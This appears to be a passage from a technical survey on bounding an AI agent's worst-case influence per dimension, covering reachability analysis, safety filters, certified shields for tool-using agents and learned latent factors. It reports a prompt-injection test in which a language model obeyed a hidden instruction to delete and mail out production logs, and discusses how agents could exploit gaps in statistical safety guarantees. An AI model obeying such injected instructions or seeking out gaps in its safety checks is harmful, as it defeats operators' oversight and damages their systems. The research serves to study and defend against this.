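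The paper doesn't split empowerment by dimension, but the method would allow it. EELMA could predict one field of a database or the contents of one folder instead of the whole later observation. The two misleading results would then become useful, because traffic to external websites and error messages would be separate dimensions, each with a high value. An operator would want to know about the traffic and could ignore the error messages. Training one estimator added about 5 per cent to the cost of collecting the WebArena runs, so training a separate one for each of a hundred fields might cost about five times as much as the runs, unless the estimators shared most of their parts.

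Accuracy would be a greater obstacle than cost. The limits on side dimensions would often be close to zero, so an error of 0.05 or 0.1 bits could exceed them. The measurement would also show no influence over a field that the agent never touched in the recorded runs, even if the agent had permission to erase it. To find out what the agent could do, testers would have to instruct it to change each protected field and record those attempts too. The result would still be only a lower bound on the agent's influence, because it would depend on how well the agent carried out those attempts.

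## How far could the agent push each dimension in the worst case?

The Gramian and empowerment both assume a limit on the agent's total energy, which the agent could use up in one large action. Most equipment instead limits the size of each action. A cooling dial, for example, can turn only so far, no matter how rarely anyone uses it. When each action is limited in size, the states the agent could bring about within a given time form the reachable set.

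### The extent of the reachable set

Suppose every input to the cooling system must lie between −1 and 1. After three steps, each temperature is a weighted sum of the inputs. The sum is largest when each input is 1 or −1, matching the sign of its weight, so the largest change is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75 degrees for the server room, 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 degrees for the office, and zero for the outdoors.

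We can use these figures to define the agent's worst-case influence on a dimension as the greatest distance along that dimension between the baseline and any state in the reachable set. Changes that would happen anyway, such as the outdoor air drifting back to normal, don't count because the baseline includes them.

| Steps | Server room | Office | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
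| 3 | 1.75 | 0.4 | 0 |
| No limit | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The Gramian gives a looser bound. Three full-size actions use three units of energy, and by the Gramian formula, that much energy could change the office temperature by 0.49 degrees. But this would take two inputs of 1.22, which is more than the dial allows.

The separate figures describe the smallest box that contains the reachable set, but the agent can't reach some corners of that box. It can warm the server room by 1.75 degrees and the office by 0.4 at the same time. But if it cools the office by 0.4, it must use full cooling for the first two steps, and the server room can then end no more than 0.25 degrees above normal. The unreachable corners don't matter for a limit on one dimension, because the agent can reach each side of the box.

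*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), distinguishes a reachable set, which contains the states a system could be in at one moment, from a reachable tube, which contains the states it could be in at any moment up to then. If an office warms at the second step and returns to normal by the third, the tube for the third step includes the warming but the set does not, so a safety limit should use the tube.

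### The price of a limit

Now suppose the office has to stay within 0.1 degrees of normal at every step up to the third. The last input doesn't reach the office in time, so the limit restricts only the first two:

```
−0.1 ≤ 0.2 u(0) ≤ 0.1
−0.1 ≤ 0.2 u(0) + 0.2 u(1) ≤ 0.1
```

The most the agent can then warm the server room by the third step is 1.375 degrees, and it gets there in a slightly surprising way:

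| Step | Input just applied | Server room | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.375 | 0.1 |

The agent begins by cooling the office slightly, which lets the office take in more heat before it reaches the upper limit. If the agent never cooled, it could achieve at most 1.25 degrees, with inputs of 0, 0.5 and 1.

The same calculation gives the price of any other limit.

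| Limit on the office | Most the server room can warm by step 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 1.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.375 |
| 0.05 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 1 |

Cutting the agent's influence over the office by three quarters, from 0.4 to 0.1 degrees, reduces its reach in the server room by about a fifth. Below 0.1, each hundredth of a degree cut from the office limit reduces that reach three times as much, because the tighter limit also leaves less room for cooling the office in advance. A designer with this table might well choose 0.1.

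Counter-steering differs from the offsetting that troubled earlier impact measures. In counter-steering, the agent makes an extra change to the office that the task doesn't require, so that it can do more elsewhere. The limit permits this because it gives the agent no reason to leave any of its allowance unused. The office temperature is never more than 0.1 degrees from normal, but it swings by 0.2 degrees between the second and third steps.

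If swings matter, the designer can add the change from one step to the next as a separate dimension. Capping that dimension at 0.1 as well brings the server room's reach back down to 1.25, and the agent no longer gains anything by cooling first.

Worse, the plan keeps the office within the limit only while the limit applies, and makes a later violation unavoidable. At the third step the server room is at 1.375 degrees and the office at 0.1. One step later the office will be at 0.2 × 1.375 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.325 degrees, more than three times the limit. No input can prevent this, because the next input takes two steps to affect the office. To rule out such plans, the designer has to know which states still allow the limit to be kept.

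### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard way to find those states when the system isn't linear. It works backwards from the states the designer wants to avoid.

The calculation starts by describing the forbidden states with a function l, which is positive where the system is safe and negative where it isn't. The forbidden set is then everything on one side of the line where l is zero, which mathematicians call a level set. For the office limit,

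```
l(x) = 0.1 − |x2|
```

This is the margin left before the office breaks its limit. Expressing the yes-or-no rule as a number makes it possible to compare one bad situation with another.

The next ingredient is the value function, V. For each starting state, suppose the agent tries as hard as it can to stay safe, and record the smallest margin it meets along the way. That smallest margin is V:

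```
V(x) = max over actions of [ min over time of l(state at that time) ]
```

With the server room at 0.25 and the office at normal, V is 0.05, because the office will warm by 0.05 degrees at the next step and the agent can bring it back after that. At the end of the counter-steering plan, V is −0.225. The office is still within its limit then, but it will go over by 0.225 degrees even with the best response.

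Nobody has to try every sequence of actions to find V. In discrete time it satisfies a short equation, which *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives in this form:

```
V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next state) }
```

The margin from here on is the smaller of the current margin and the best margin available from the next state. A computer starts with V equal to l and applies the equation repeatedly, each time accounting for danger one step further ahead.

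When time is continuous, the same reasoning leads to a differential equation. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, write it as

```
min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, t),  l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0,     V(x, T) = l(x)

H(x, t) = max over u, min over d, of  ∇V · f(x, u, d)
```

Here f is the velocity of the state and ∇V is the slope of V in each direction, so their product is the rate at which V rises as the state moves. H is the best such rate the agent can secure. The other term, l − V, keeps V from exceeding the present margin, so a state that breaks the limit and later recovers still counts as a failure.

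In the equation, d stands for disturbances, which are influences that neither the agent nor the designer controls. The equation treats them as an opponent trying to make the system fail. In the tutorial by Bansal and colleagues, this opponent may respond to the agent's present input. Draughts don't respond to the agent, but a guarantee has to cover the worst possible draught for whatever input the agent chooses. Suppose draughts can shift the office temperature by up to 0.05 degrees at each step. If the agent has to respect the limit whatever the draughts do, the warming it can guarantee in the server room by the third step falls from 1.375 degrees to 1.06.

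The states where V is negative make up the backward reachable tube, from which failure is unavoidable against the worst disturbance. The other states are safe (textbooks differ on which side the boundary belongs to). The safe action in any state is the u that achieves the maximum. Bansal and Tomlin point out that the system can take any action inside the safe set, provided it switches to the safe action at the boundary. An agent's operator can therefore pair almost any controller with a filter that overrides it only when needed.

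For the office, with no draughts and no end to the limit, the safe set is small enough to write down:

```
|x2| ≤ 0.1    and    |0.2 x1 + 0.5 x2| ≤ 0.1
```

The office only has to be within its limit now and at the next step, because the agent always has time to deal with anything later. The warmest server room in this set is at 0.75 degrees, with the office at −0.1. The permanent limit therefore cuts the agent's reach in the server room from 1.375 to 0.75, so a limit's effect depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the agent has to hold the server room at a steady temperature, the highest it can reach is 0.25, because the office settles at two fifths of the server room's excess.

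### What the agent could do and what it can't avoid

There are two kinds of backward tube, and it is easy to compute the wrong one. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2016) calls them the maximal and minimal tubes. The maximal tube contains every state from which at least one sequence of actions leads to the target, while the minimal tube contains only the states from which every sequence does.

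Robotics researchers who want to avoid collisions normally compute the minimal tube, because they trust the controller to steer away if it can. Measuring worst-case influence requires the maximal tube, because the agent isn't trusted to do the same. When the whole building is at its normal temperature, the cooling agent is well outside the minimal tube of the office limit, since doing nothing keeps the office safe. But it is inside the maximal tube, since it could warm the office by 0.4 degrees in three steps. A safety filter can overrule the agent at the last moment, so it only has to keep the agent out of the minimal tube.

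To work out how hot the office could get, a cautious designer also reverses the assumption about disturbances, so that the draughts add to the agent's heating instead of opposing it. With draughts of up to 0.05 degrees per step, the office could reach 0.4875 degrees above normal in three steps. Only 0.4 degrees of that is the agent's influence, because the baseline includes the same draughts.

### Why grids run out

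The usual way to solve the equation is to lay a grid over the state space and store V at every point. With 51 points along each dimension, the two rooms need 2,601 points. Four dimensions need 6.8 million, and ten need about 10 to the power of 17.

Hardware has improved a lot, but the computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Researchers used to compute reachable tubes once, in advance, and rely on them even if conditions changed. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, present a solver that can recompute a three-dimensional tube 112 times a second on a workstation's graphics card. But a four-dimensional problem with 51 points along each side takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for a robot that has to react 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen say they "only move the constants", and at the same speed per point, ten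 dimensions would take more than a century. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit for grids at about five dimensions and report that attempts at seven used grids so coarse that errors soon built up.

Linear systems avoid this problem for worst-case influence. The sum of the unsigned weights needs one row of numbers per dimension, so a thousand dimensions take a thousand times as much computation as one. Bansal and colleagues describe a related shortcut, the Hopf formula, which gives V for a linear system at a single state by solving an optimization problem without a grid.

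For nonlinear systems, the most attractive option is to split the problem. Chen and colleagues look for self-contained subsystems, which are groups of variables, possibly overlapping, whose future depends only on each other and on the inputs. For example, a simple model of a car has two position coordinates and a heading. Each coordinate forms a group with the heading, so one three-dimensional problem becomes two two-dimensional problems. They used this method to compute tubes for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). In the cases their theorems cover, the splitting adds no error of its own, though disturbances can make the result slightly too cautious.

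This suits limits on separate dimensions very well. Suppose a hundred offices border the server room. Each office forms a self-contained pair with the server room, so the designer can solve a hundred small problems instead of one with 101 dimensions. To find out whether the agent could break any limit in the worst case, it is enough to check each pair's limit separately.

Keeping all the limits at once is harder. If one office is about to get too cold and another too warm, the agent may be able to protect either one but not both, because they depend on the same cooling unit. Calculated separately, each office would count as safe, even though the building as a whole is not. So the separate calculations are enough to measure influence, but not to build a filter that protects every office at once.

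When the variables don't separate cleanly, Bansal and colleagues describe treating one of them as a disturbance. A designer could ignore how the server room behaves and assume only that it stays within 2 degrees of normal, the furthest the agent can ever push it. The calculation would then show that the agent could warm the office by 0.7 degrees in three steps, when the true figure is 0.4. This error is safer than an underestimate, and it disappears over a long period because both figures approach 0.8.

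### Learning the value function

DeepReach, Bansal and Tomlin's method, replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. The training procedure picks random states and times, substitutes the network's output into the differential equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch, because no table of correct answers exists to train it on. Training begins at the final moment, where V equals l, and moves gradually back in time. The network is built from sine waves because the safe action depends on the slopes of V, which the more common piecewise linear networks represent poorly.

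The computation now grows with the complexity of V rather than the number of grid points. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on a nine-dimensional vehicle collision-avoidance problem and a ten-dimensional narrow-passage problem. Later researchers have built the final condition into the network and used simpler controllers to warm-start training, according to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026). But *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that DeepReach still needs a lot of data and struggles with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints.

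Learning the value loses the guarantee, because a learned value can be far from the true one, as *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) warns, and a small average mismatch during training doesn't rule out a large error somewhere. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore treats the learned safe set as only a candidate. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to shrink the candidate until, with a chosen confidence, at most a small fraction ε of the states left in it are unsafe.

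That guarantee is sensible against bad luck but much weaker against an agent that looks for gaps, because ε describes states drawn at random and a capable agent doesn't choose its states at random. If one state in a thousand is wrongly marked safe and offers a large reward, training may lead the agent to it.

Hard guarantees exist, but only for small systems. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove that if the network's error at the final time is at most ε1, and its mismatch with the equation is at most ε2 everywhere, then its value is within

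```
ε1 + ε2 × (time remaining)
```

of the true one. To establish "everywhere", they use a solver that either finds a state where the mismatch is too large or proves that none exists. Any state it finds goes back into training. Their worked case has two dimensions, a position and a velocity.

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) reach six dimensions, using networks with two layers of 32 units. They make the problem easier by fixing a backup controller in advance and certifying only the states from which that controller stays safe. For a six-dimensional robot arm, the certified region covered about 70 per cent of the states that were actually safe under the backup controller, up from 49 per cent with an earlier training method. In five simulated races around obstacles, a small car crashed every time under its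 normal controller and four times under the backup controller alone. It never crashed when the certified filter switched between the two. The proof assumes that a neural model of the car under the backup controller is exact, but learned models always have some error.

### Reachability in a learned latent space

All these methods need someone to write down the state as a list of variables. A robot that works from camera images has no such list, so researchers train a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how those numbers respond to actions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) carries out the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation on the latent state. People label images that show a failure, a classifier trained on those labels serves as l, and reinforcement learning estimates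 V from futures that the world model predicts. One of the paper's latent states has 544 dimensions, which is too many for an exact solution.

This method works even when nobody knows how to write the forbidden set as a formula, as with a spill. *AnySafe* (2025) also lets a user change the forbidden set while the robot is running, by supplying an image of what to avoid. To limit dimensions separately, a designer could train one classifier per side dimension, each on images in which that dimension had changed too much. None of these papers does this, but nothing in the method prevents it.

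The guarantee weakens again when it covers only a model's latent state, and more computing power can't fix this. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a certificate about the latent state doesn't automatically certify the real system, and that a filter fails when the latent state leaves out information that safety depends on. For example, a camera in the server room doesn't show the office thermometer, so a world model trained on its images may contain no information about the office temperature. In that case, no filter built on that model can protect the office temperature.

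World models can also be wrong about situations they haven't seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) finds that optimistic predictions in these situations cause safety filters to miss new failures and even familiar ones. This is a problem for a worst-case measure because the worst action is often missing from the recorded data.

### Agents that call tools

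The backward calculation also works for an agent that edits files and sends messages, where there are no velocities or slopes, if the agent's world has a finite number of states. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models. A filter, called a shield, sits between the agent and its tools, and the calculation bounds the probability that any agent behind the shield reaches an unsafe state before its task ends.

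Their state is a short list of yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected directory. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person. The shield lists the actions it permits in each state. The argument needs four assumptions:

1. Given the present facts and the action, nothing else in the history affects the probabilities of what happens next.
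2. Unsafe states are permanent.
3. From any state that isn't yet unsafe, HALT leads to a safe stop.
4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

If the transition probabilities P were known, the highest risk with k steps left would follow from a recursion:

```
V_0(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise
V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of
         [ sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) × V_(k−1)(s') ]
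```

V stays at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 after a safe stop. The maximum now represents an agent doing its best to cause harm, rather than one doing its best to stay safe as it did earlier, so this is a probabilistic version of the maximal tube.

Nobody knows P, so Baheri and Wei estimate it from logs. For each state and action, the engineer lists the possible outcomes. The logs provide the observed frequencies, and a standard inequality gives a margin of error β around them. The recursion then uses the worst probabilities within that margin, shifting up to β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous. If the logs contain too few examples of an action in some state, the calculation uses the worst outcome on the list. The result is an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the risk from every agent that respects the shield, so the operator can replace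 the language model without redoing the calculation.

In a small grid world where Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, their shield certified a risk of at most 0.072, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.009. They also built a simulated file system and logged 4,000 episodes of a well-behaved scripted agent, none of which contained the harmful sequences. A simpler method that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The shield blocked the adversary while forbidding only 4.2 per cent of the combinations of state and action.

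Finally, they tested seven controllers behind that shield: the scripted agent and three sizes of Qwen2.5 language model, with each model run at two settings of randomness. Some episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the largest model obeyed it in 31 of 39 attacked episodes at the less random setting. With the shield, there were no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes, and that model completed its task just as often as it did without the shield.

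These are small, old models, but the theorem doesn't depend on the agent's skill. A stronger agent mainly threatens the assumptions, because it is more likely to find a harmful route that the engineer's list of facts doesn't describe. Baheri and Wei test the first assumption by checking whether earlier states help to predict the next one, which would mean the list is inadequate. The test detected the deletion of an important fact, but they caution that a list can pass and still be inadequate.

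### From "unsafe" to "dimension i has changed"

The unsafe condition in this method can be any fact that stays true once it becomes true. To turn the certificate into a measure of influence on one dimension, a designer could use

```
unsafe_i = "dimension i has been more than c_i away from
            its baseline at some point during this task"
```

where c_i is the tolerance for that dimension. The words "at some point" make the condition permanent even when the change itself is reversible, so the second assumption holds automatically. With every action permitted, the recursion gives the highest probability with which any agent could change dimension i. With the shield in place, it gives the influence that remains. The designer can then set a separate ceiling for each dimension and remove permissions until every ceiling holds. Baheri and Wei don't take this step, and no other published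 work appears to.

Tracking twenty dimensions in one model would multiply the number of states by about a million. Using twenty separate models, each with one extra fact, would only double the number of states in each, as long as each list of facts satisfies the first assumption. If each model had 50 uncertain combinations of state and action, keeping the same overall confidence would then take roughly 40 per cent more observations.

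A bigger obstacle is the number of observations needed for a low ceiling. Suppose an action can leave a record either "changed" or "unchanged", and the logs show 4,000 uses with no change. With 50 uncertain combinations and 95 per cent confidence, the margin still allows a 3.1 per cent chance of change per use, or 27 per cent over ten uses. Bringing the ten-use figure down to 1 per cent would take about 3.8 million observations. Denying the agent write access to the record is far easier, and it removes "changed" from the list of possible outcomes. The certificate then depends on the reliability of the access control and hardly at all on the logs.

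The third assumption also needs care outside software. In the server room, stopping at the end of the counter-steering plan doesn't keep the office from warming to 0.325 degrees. A designer would have to treat every state from which the breach is unavoidable as already unsafe, and finding those states takes a backward calculation like the one for the office.

### Sampling an opaque system

If nobody can list the possible outcomes, a tester can still try many inputs and record what happens. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) estimates reachable sets this way for language and image models. It treats the model as the system being controlled, with a user's prompts as the inputs and a measured property of the model's answer, such as its formality, as the output. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) also treats the model as a system for people to steer. To measure an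 agent's influence, a tester would instead use the agent's actions as the inputs and one dimension of the world as the output.

Cheng and colleagues divide the range of the output into N bins and ask how many random trials m are enough to find every bin that turns up with probability at least p. With confidence 1 − δ, it is enough that

```
m ≥ max( N,  log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )
```

For ten bins, p = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 104 trials. It assumes nothing about how the system works inside. Six dimensions with ten bins each have a million combinations, so a joint estimate needs at least a million trials, while separate estimates of the six dimensions can all use the same 139 trials.

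In their experiments, they found less control than users might expect. They asked three small language models for text with a given level of formality and corrected them over five turns. None of the models could reach the full range of formality from nearly all starting points when the first prompt had no examples, but two could when it had five.

The guarantee is weak as a safety limit because of p: it covers only outcomes that are reasonably common under the tester's own way of choosing inputs. Suppose one command in a million deletes a database. A tester picking commands at random would need about 3.7 million trials before a clean result was good evidence that no such command existed, but an agent that had read the manual could issue it on the first try.

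## Where do the dimensions come from if nobody has written them down?

For an agent that edits a database, the designer can copy the list of dimensions from the table definitions. Camera images, emails and activity logs come without such a list, so a model has to learn the dimensions from data. A learned dimension that nobody named in advance is called a latent factor. Limiting the agent's influence on each latent factor separately makes sense only if each factor corresponds to a single thing in the world, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

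### From images, text and logs to factors

An encoder is a neural network that turns an observation into a short list of numbers. A designer can train it together with a second network, the decoder, which learns to rebuild the observation from the list. Ten numbers can't hold every pixel of an image, so the encoder has to keep whatever helps most with the rebuilding. A variational autoencoder also adds noise to the numbers and pushes them towards independent bell curves. The same approach works for text and logs once another model has converted the words or entries into numbers. A designer could use a world model's predictions about such a list to calculate a Gramian entry or a number of bits for every factor.

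These calculations are only useful if the model has identified the true factors. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) counts a true factor as identified when an invertible function links it to a single learned factor. The learned factors can be in any order and on any scale, so a model might list the office before the server room and record 20 degrees as −1.3. These differences don't change the agent's influence in bits, but to apply a limit set in degrees, someone would have to calibrate each factor against a thermometer.

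Mixing the factors is more serious because the Gramian's diagonal depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a model learns the sum and the difference of the two room temperatures. The designer notices that the sum follows the cooling task, so they exempt it and strictly limit the difference. With large enough inputs, the agent can then leave both rooms ten degrees too warm without changing the difference.

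### Why observations alone are not enough

Suppose that z1 and z2 are the temperatures of two rooms, each measured in units of its usual spread, and that they vary independently along standard bell curves. The probability density of any pair of temperatures is

```
p(z1, z2) = (1 / 2π) × exp( −(z1² + z2²) / 2 )
```

We can also describe the same rooms by y1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and y2 = (z1 − z2)/√2, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. Squaring and adding gives y1² + y2² = z1² + z2², so the density has the same form in the new variables. This means y1 and y2 are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. For any decoder that draws images from z1 and z2, a second decoder can take y1 and y2, convert them back, and draw the same images equally often. More images can't help anyone choose between the two decoders, and every other angle of rotation gives another equally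 good description.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem extends beyond bell curves. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many other descriptions have the same distribution, and in each of them every new factor depends on every old one. With uniformly distributed factors, for example, one can convert each to a bell curve, rotate them together, and convert back. Unsupervised learning, which uses observations without labels, therefore can't recover the true factors without further assumptions about both the model and the data. It is enough, for example, to assume that the observations are linear mixtures of independent variables that are not normally distributed. But no similar result holds in general for nonlinear mixtures such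 as camera images.

Real images might have had enough structure for a model to learn the true factors despite the theorem. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, and scored how well the learned factors matched the true ones. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in the scores. The method and its strength setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. In many cases, differences in the seed led a model with a bad setting to score higher than one with a good setting.

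They also found no reliable way to recognize a lucky run without knowing the true factors. When they picked the best setting on one set of images and used it on another, it did at least as well as a random choice 59 per cent of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores sometimes disagree about which models have separated the factors. A designer who has only images would therefore not know which model's factors to limit.

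### What interventions and actions add

An intervention, a deliberate change to a variable from outside the system, can supply the missing information. Normally a warm server room goes with a warm office, so a plot of the two temperatures forms a slanted band. If somebody sets the office temperature by hand, regardless of the server room, the band becomes a rectangle whose sides run along the true axes. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves that such geometric traces can identify the factors.

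*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) applies interventions to sequences of images. It requires a record of which factors received an intervention at each step, but not of the values they took. It also assumes that factors affect each other only from one step to the next. A successor, iCITRIS, allows effects within a step, but according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) it requires each intervention to cut the variable off completely from its usual causes.

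Even with these records, two factors can be impossible to tell apart if every intervention changes both or neither. CITRIS also recovers only the part of a factor that the interventions change. In an example from Lippe and colleagues, a ball moves freely inside one of two boxes, and interventions move it to the other box without changing its position within the box. CITRIS can then isolate which box the ball is in, but it can't assign the position within the box to any factor. Recovering only the part that interventions change suits a measure of influence, which concerns what an agent can change, as long as the interventions in the data include everything the agent will be able to do.

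Most logs record what an agent did but not which variables it changed. The same group dropped the need for that record a year later. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, assume instead that each variable has exactly two modes of behaviour, one when the agent interacts with it and one when it doesn't. Suppose one button warms the server room by a degree and another warms the office by a degree:

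| Buttons pressed | Server room | Office | Sum / √2 | Difference / √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server room | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Office | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A single on-off switch can describe each room, which has two possible averages, but not the sum or the difference, which each have three. The rotated description therefore doesn't fit the model.

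The full theorem also requires that the agent interact with each variable in a distinct pattern and that the effects of these interactions vary enough. For variables with bell-curve noise, this means the effect must depend on the previous state differently for each variable. If the previous state doesn't affect which variables an action touches, the method can handle K variables with only log2 K (rounded down) plus two actions. That is eight actions for a hundred variables, where an earlier method needed at least 201.

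Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT on a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, such as the state of the stove and the position of a plate. They measured R², the share of a true variable's variation that a learned factor can predict. The average R² between each variable and its matching factor was 0.96, compared with 0.48 to 0.63 for three earlier methods. Each variable's highest R² with any other factor averaged 0.15 (ideally zero). Most of the remaining confusion was between the egg and the plate, which can't occupy the same place or be held by the agent at the same time. In a simulation of a three-fingered robot and a cube, the two averages were 0.97 and 0.01, although the researchers counted the cube's position, speed and rotation as one variable because the robot always affects them together.

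BISCUIT also learns which actions affect which factor in the current state. In the kitchen, an action is a click on the picture, and the learned map showed the region where a click would affect each object. The plate's region moved when the plate did. The map is a yes-or-no measure of influence on each dimension, learned from images.

*From Pixels to Factors* has a simpler test, which compares each action with doing nothing. Its method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), learns the ratio

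```
log [ T(next image | image, action) / T(next image | image, no action) ]
```

where T is the probability of the next image. If an action affects only one factor, the probabilities of all the others cancel, and the ratio depends only on the factor that the action changed. In DoorKey, a small game in which the agent fetches a key to open a door, the average R² between each true factor and its match was 0.57, and the strongest link to another factor averaged 0.25. ACF did not find the door's vertical position, which stays fixed during each game. For a measure of influence that omission does no harm, because the agent can't move the door.

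But ACF's guarantee covers only factors that some action can change in a single step, and the cooling agent's input takes two steps to reach the office. BISCUIT's guarantee doesn't apply either, because the agent never interacts with the office directly, so the office has no interaction pattern of its own. Neither method is guaranteed to identify the one side dimension that the agent can influence. The designer could fix this by switching a portable heater in the office on and off while collecting the data.

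### Prediction, planning and separate limits

Several papers from 2026 study JEPAs, world models that predict the encoding of the next observation instead of its pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives conditions under which one version recovers the true state exactly, up to a rotation or reflection. One condition is that the true factors are normally distributed. This recovery is enough for many kinds of planning, because a rotation preserves distances. An agent that has to get as close as possible to a target state would choose the same plan with the recovered state as with the true one. But a rotation can replace the separate values for two rooms with their sum and difference, so the recovered dimensions aren't enough for setting a separate limit on each room.

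*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that the result also leaves open how the state responds to actions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) warns that accurate prediction does not in general recover the causes of what the model observes. It derives conditions under which a model trained on actions does recover them, and reports that the method tolerates moderate violations of those conditions. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), a guarantee about the representation does not specify the causal variables or which of them an action targets. A designer needs to know both to limit an agent's influence on each variable.

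Methods for learning the dimensions from data have a poor record outside simulations. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test from a tunnel containing a coloured light, two rotating polarizing filters, several sensors and a camera. Five known settings control everything: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with the right answers could read all five from the images, so the images contained enough information. None of the three methods they tried recovered all five.

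A method that compares images from before and after interventions scored 0.89 out of 1 on simulated images of the tunnel but only 0.29 on real ones, apparently because of the real camera's noise. On the real images, it also produced very different causal diagrams across five runs from different random starting points. CITRIS was given the full record of interventions, but its average R² was only 0.09 on the real images and 0.12 on the simulated ones. Gamella and colleagues left out a step from the original CITRIS paper that uses the true factors to select the best model, since a real user would not know those factors. They could not establish whether CITRIS failed because of its assumptions or its training.

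The tunnel has five factors and no people in it. Until methods can pass tests like the tunnel, a designer should treat a learned factor as a guess about what varies in the world, and check it by changing the real variable and seeing which learned factors change.

### Sorting factors by control and reward

A related line of research sorts factors by whether the agent can affect them, without naming them. In 2018 Thomas Dietterich and colleagues proposed removing exogenous variables, the ones the agent's actions cannot affect, so that the agent would learn faster. In the server-room example, that would remove the outdoor temperature. If the sorting is right, removing these variables doesn't change a measure of influence, because the agent's influence on them is zero. But a variable can stop being exogenous, as a database does once the agent obtains its password.

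Inverse models find the controllable part of the state by predicting which action led from one state to the next. A one-step inverse model would leave out the office, because the action is u(t) = x1(t+1) − 0.5 x1(t), and an encoder that keeps only the server-room temperature x1 can predict it perfectly. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness when a robot arm pushes an object. An inverse model easily captures the arm, which the agent controls directly, but capturing the object is harder.

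A 2022 method called AC-State instead predicts the first action from the current state and a state several steps later. Two steps are enough to bring the office back:

```
x1(t+2) = 0.25 x1(t) + 0.5 u(t) + u(t+1)
x2(t+2) = 0.2 x1(t) + 0.25 x2(t) + 0.2 u(t)
```

The later input u(t+1) obscures u(t) in the server room but hasn't yet reached the office. The office temperature therefore reveals u(t) exactly, so keeping that temperature in the encoding helps predict u(t). In 2024 Alexander Levine and colleagues found cases where AC-State still fails to learn the controllable state correctly. Their correction also trains the encoder so that the current encoding and action predict the next encoding.

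Other methods sort by reward as well. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of an agent's states, actions and rewards. Denoised MDPs, another method from 2022, divide the state in four by asking whether the agent can control a factor and whether the factor matters for its reward. If the cooling agent's reward depends on the server room and the running costs, the division might look like this:

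| | Matters for the reward | Does not matter for the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can control it** | Server-room temperature | Office temperature |
| **The agent cannot control it** | Outdoor temperature | Traffic outside |

The method aims to keep only the top left cell for planning. The top right cell contains what the agent can change without affecting its reward, which is where side effects occur. Discarding this cell from the world model may make the agent better at its job, but may also remove the office from any measure of influence built on that model. The division between the two cells also depends on the task, because the reward defines it.

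Researchers discard this information because it uses up the model's capacity. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run in front of either a plain background or a complex one. Even their smallest world model did well with the plain background. The complex background made performance much worse, even though the task needed no more information, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

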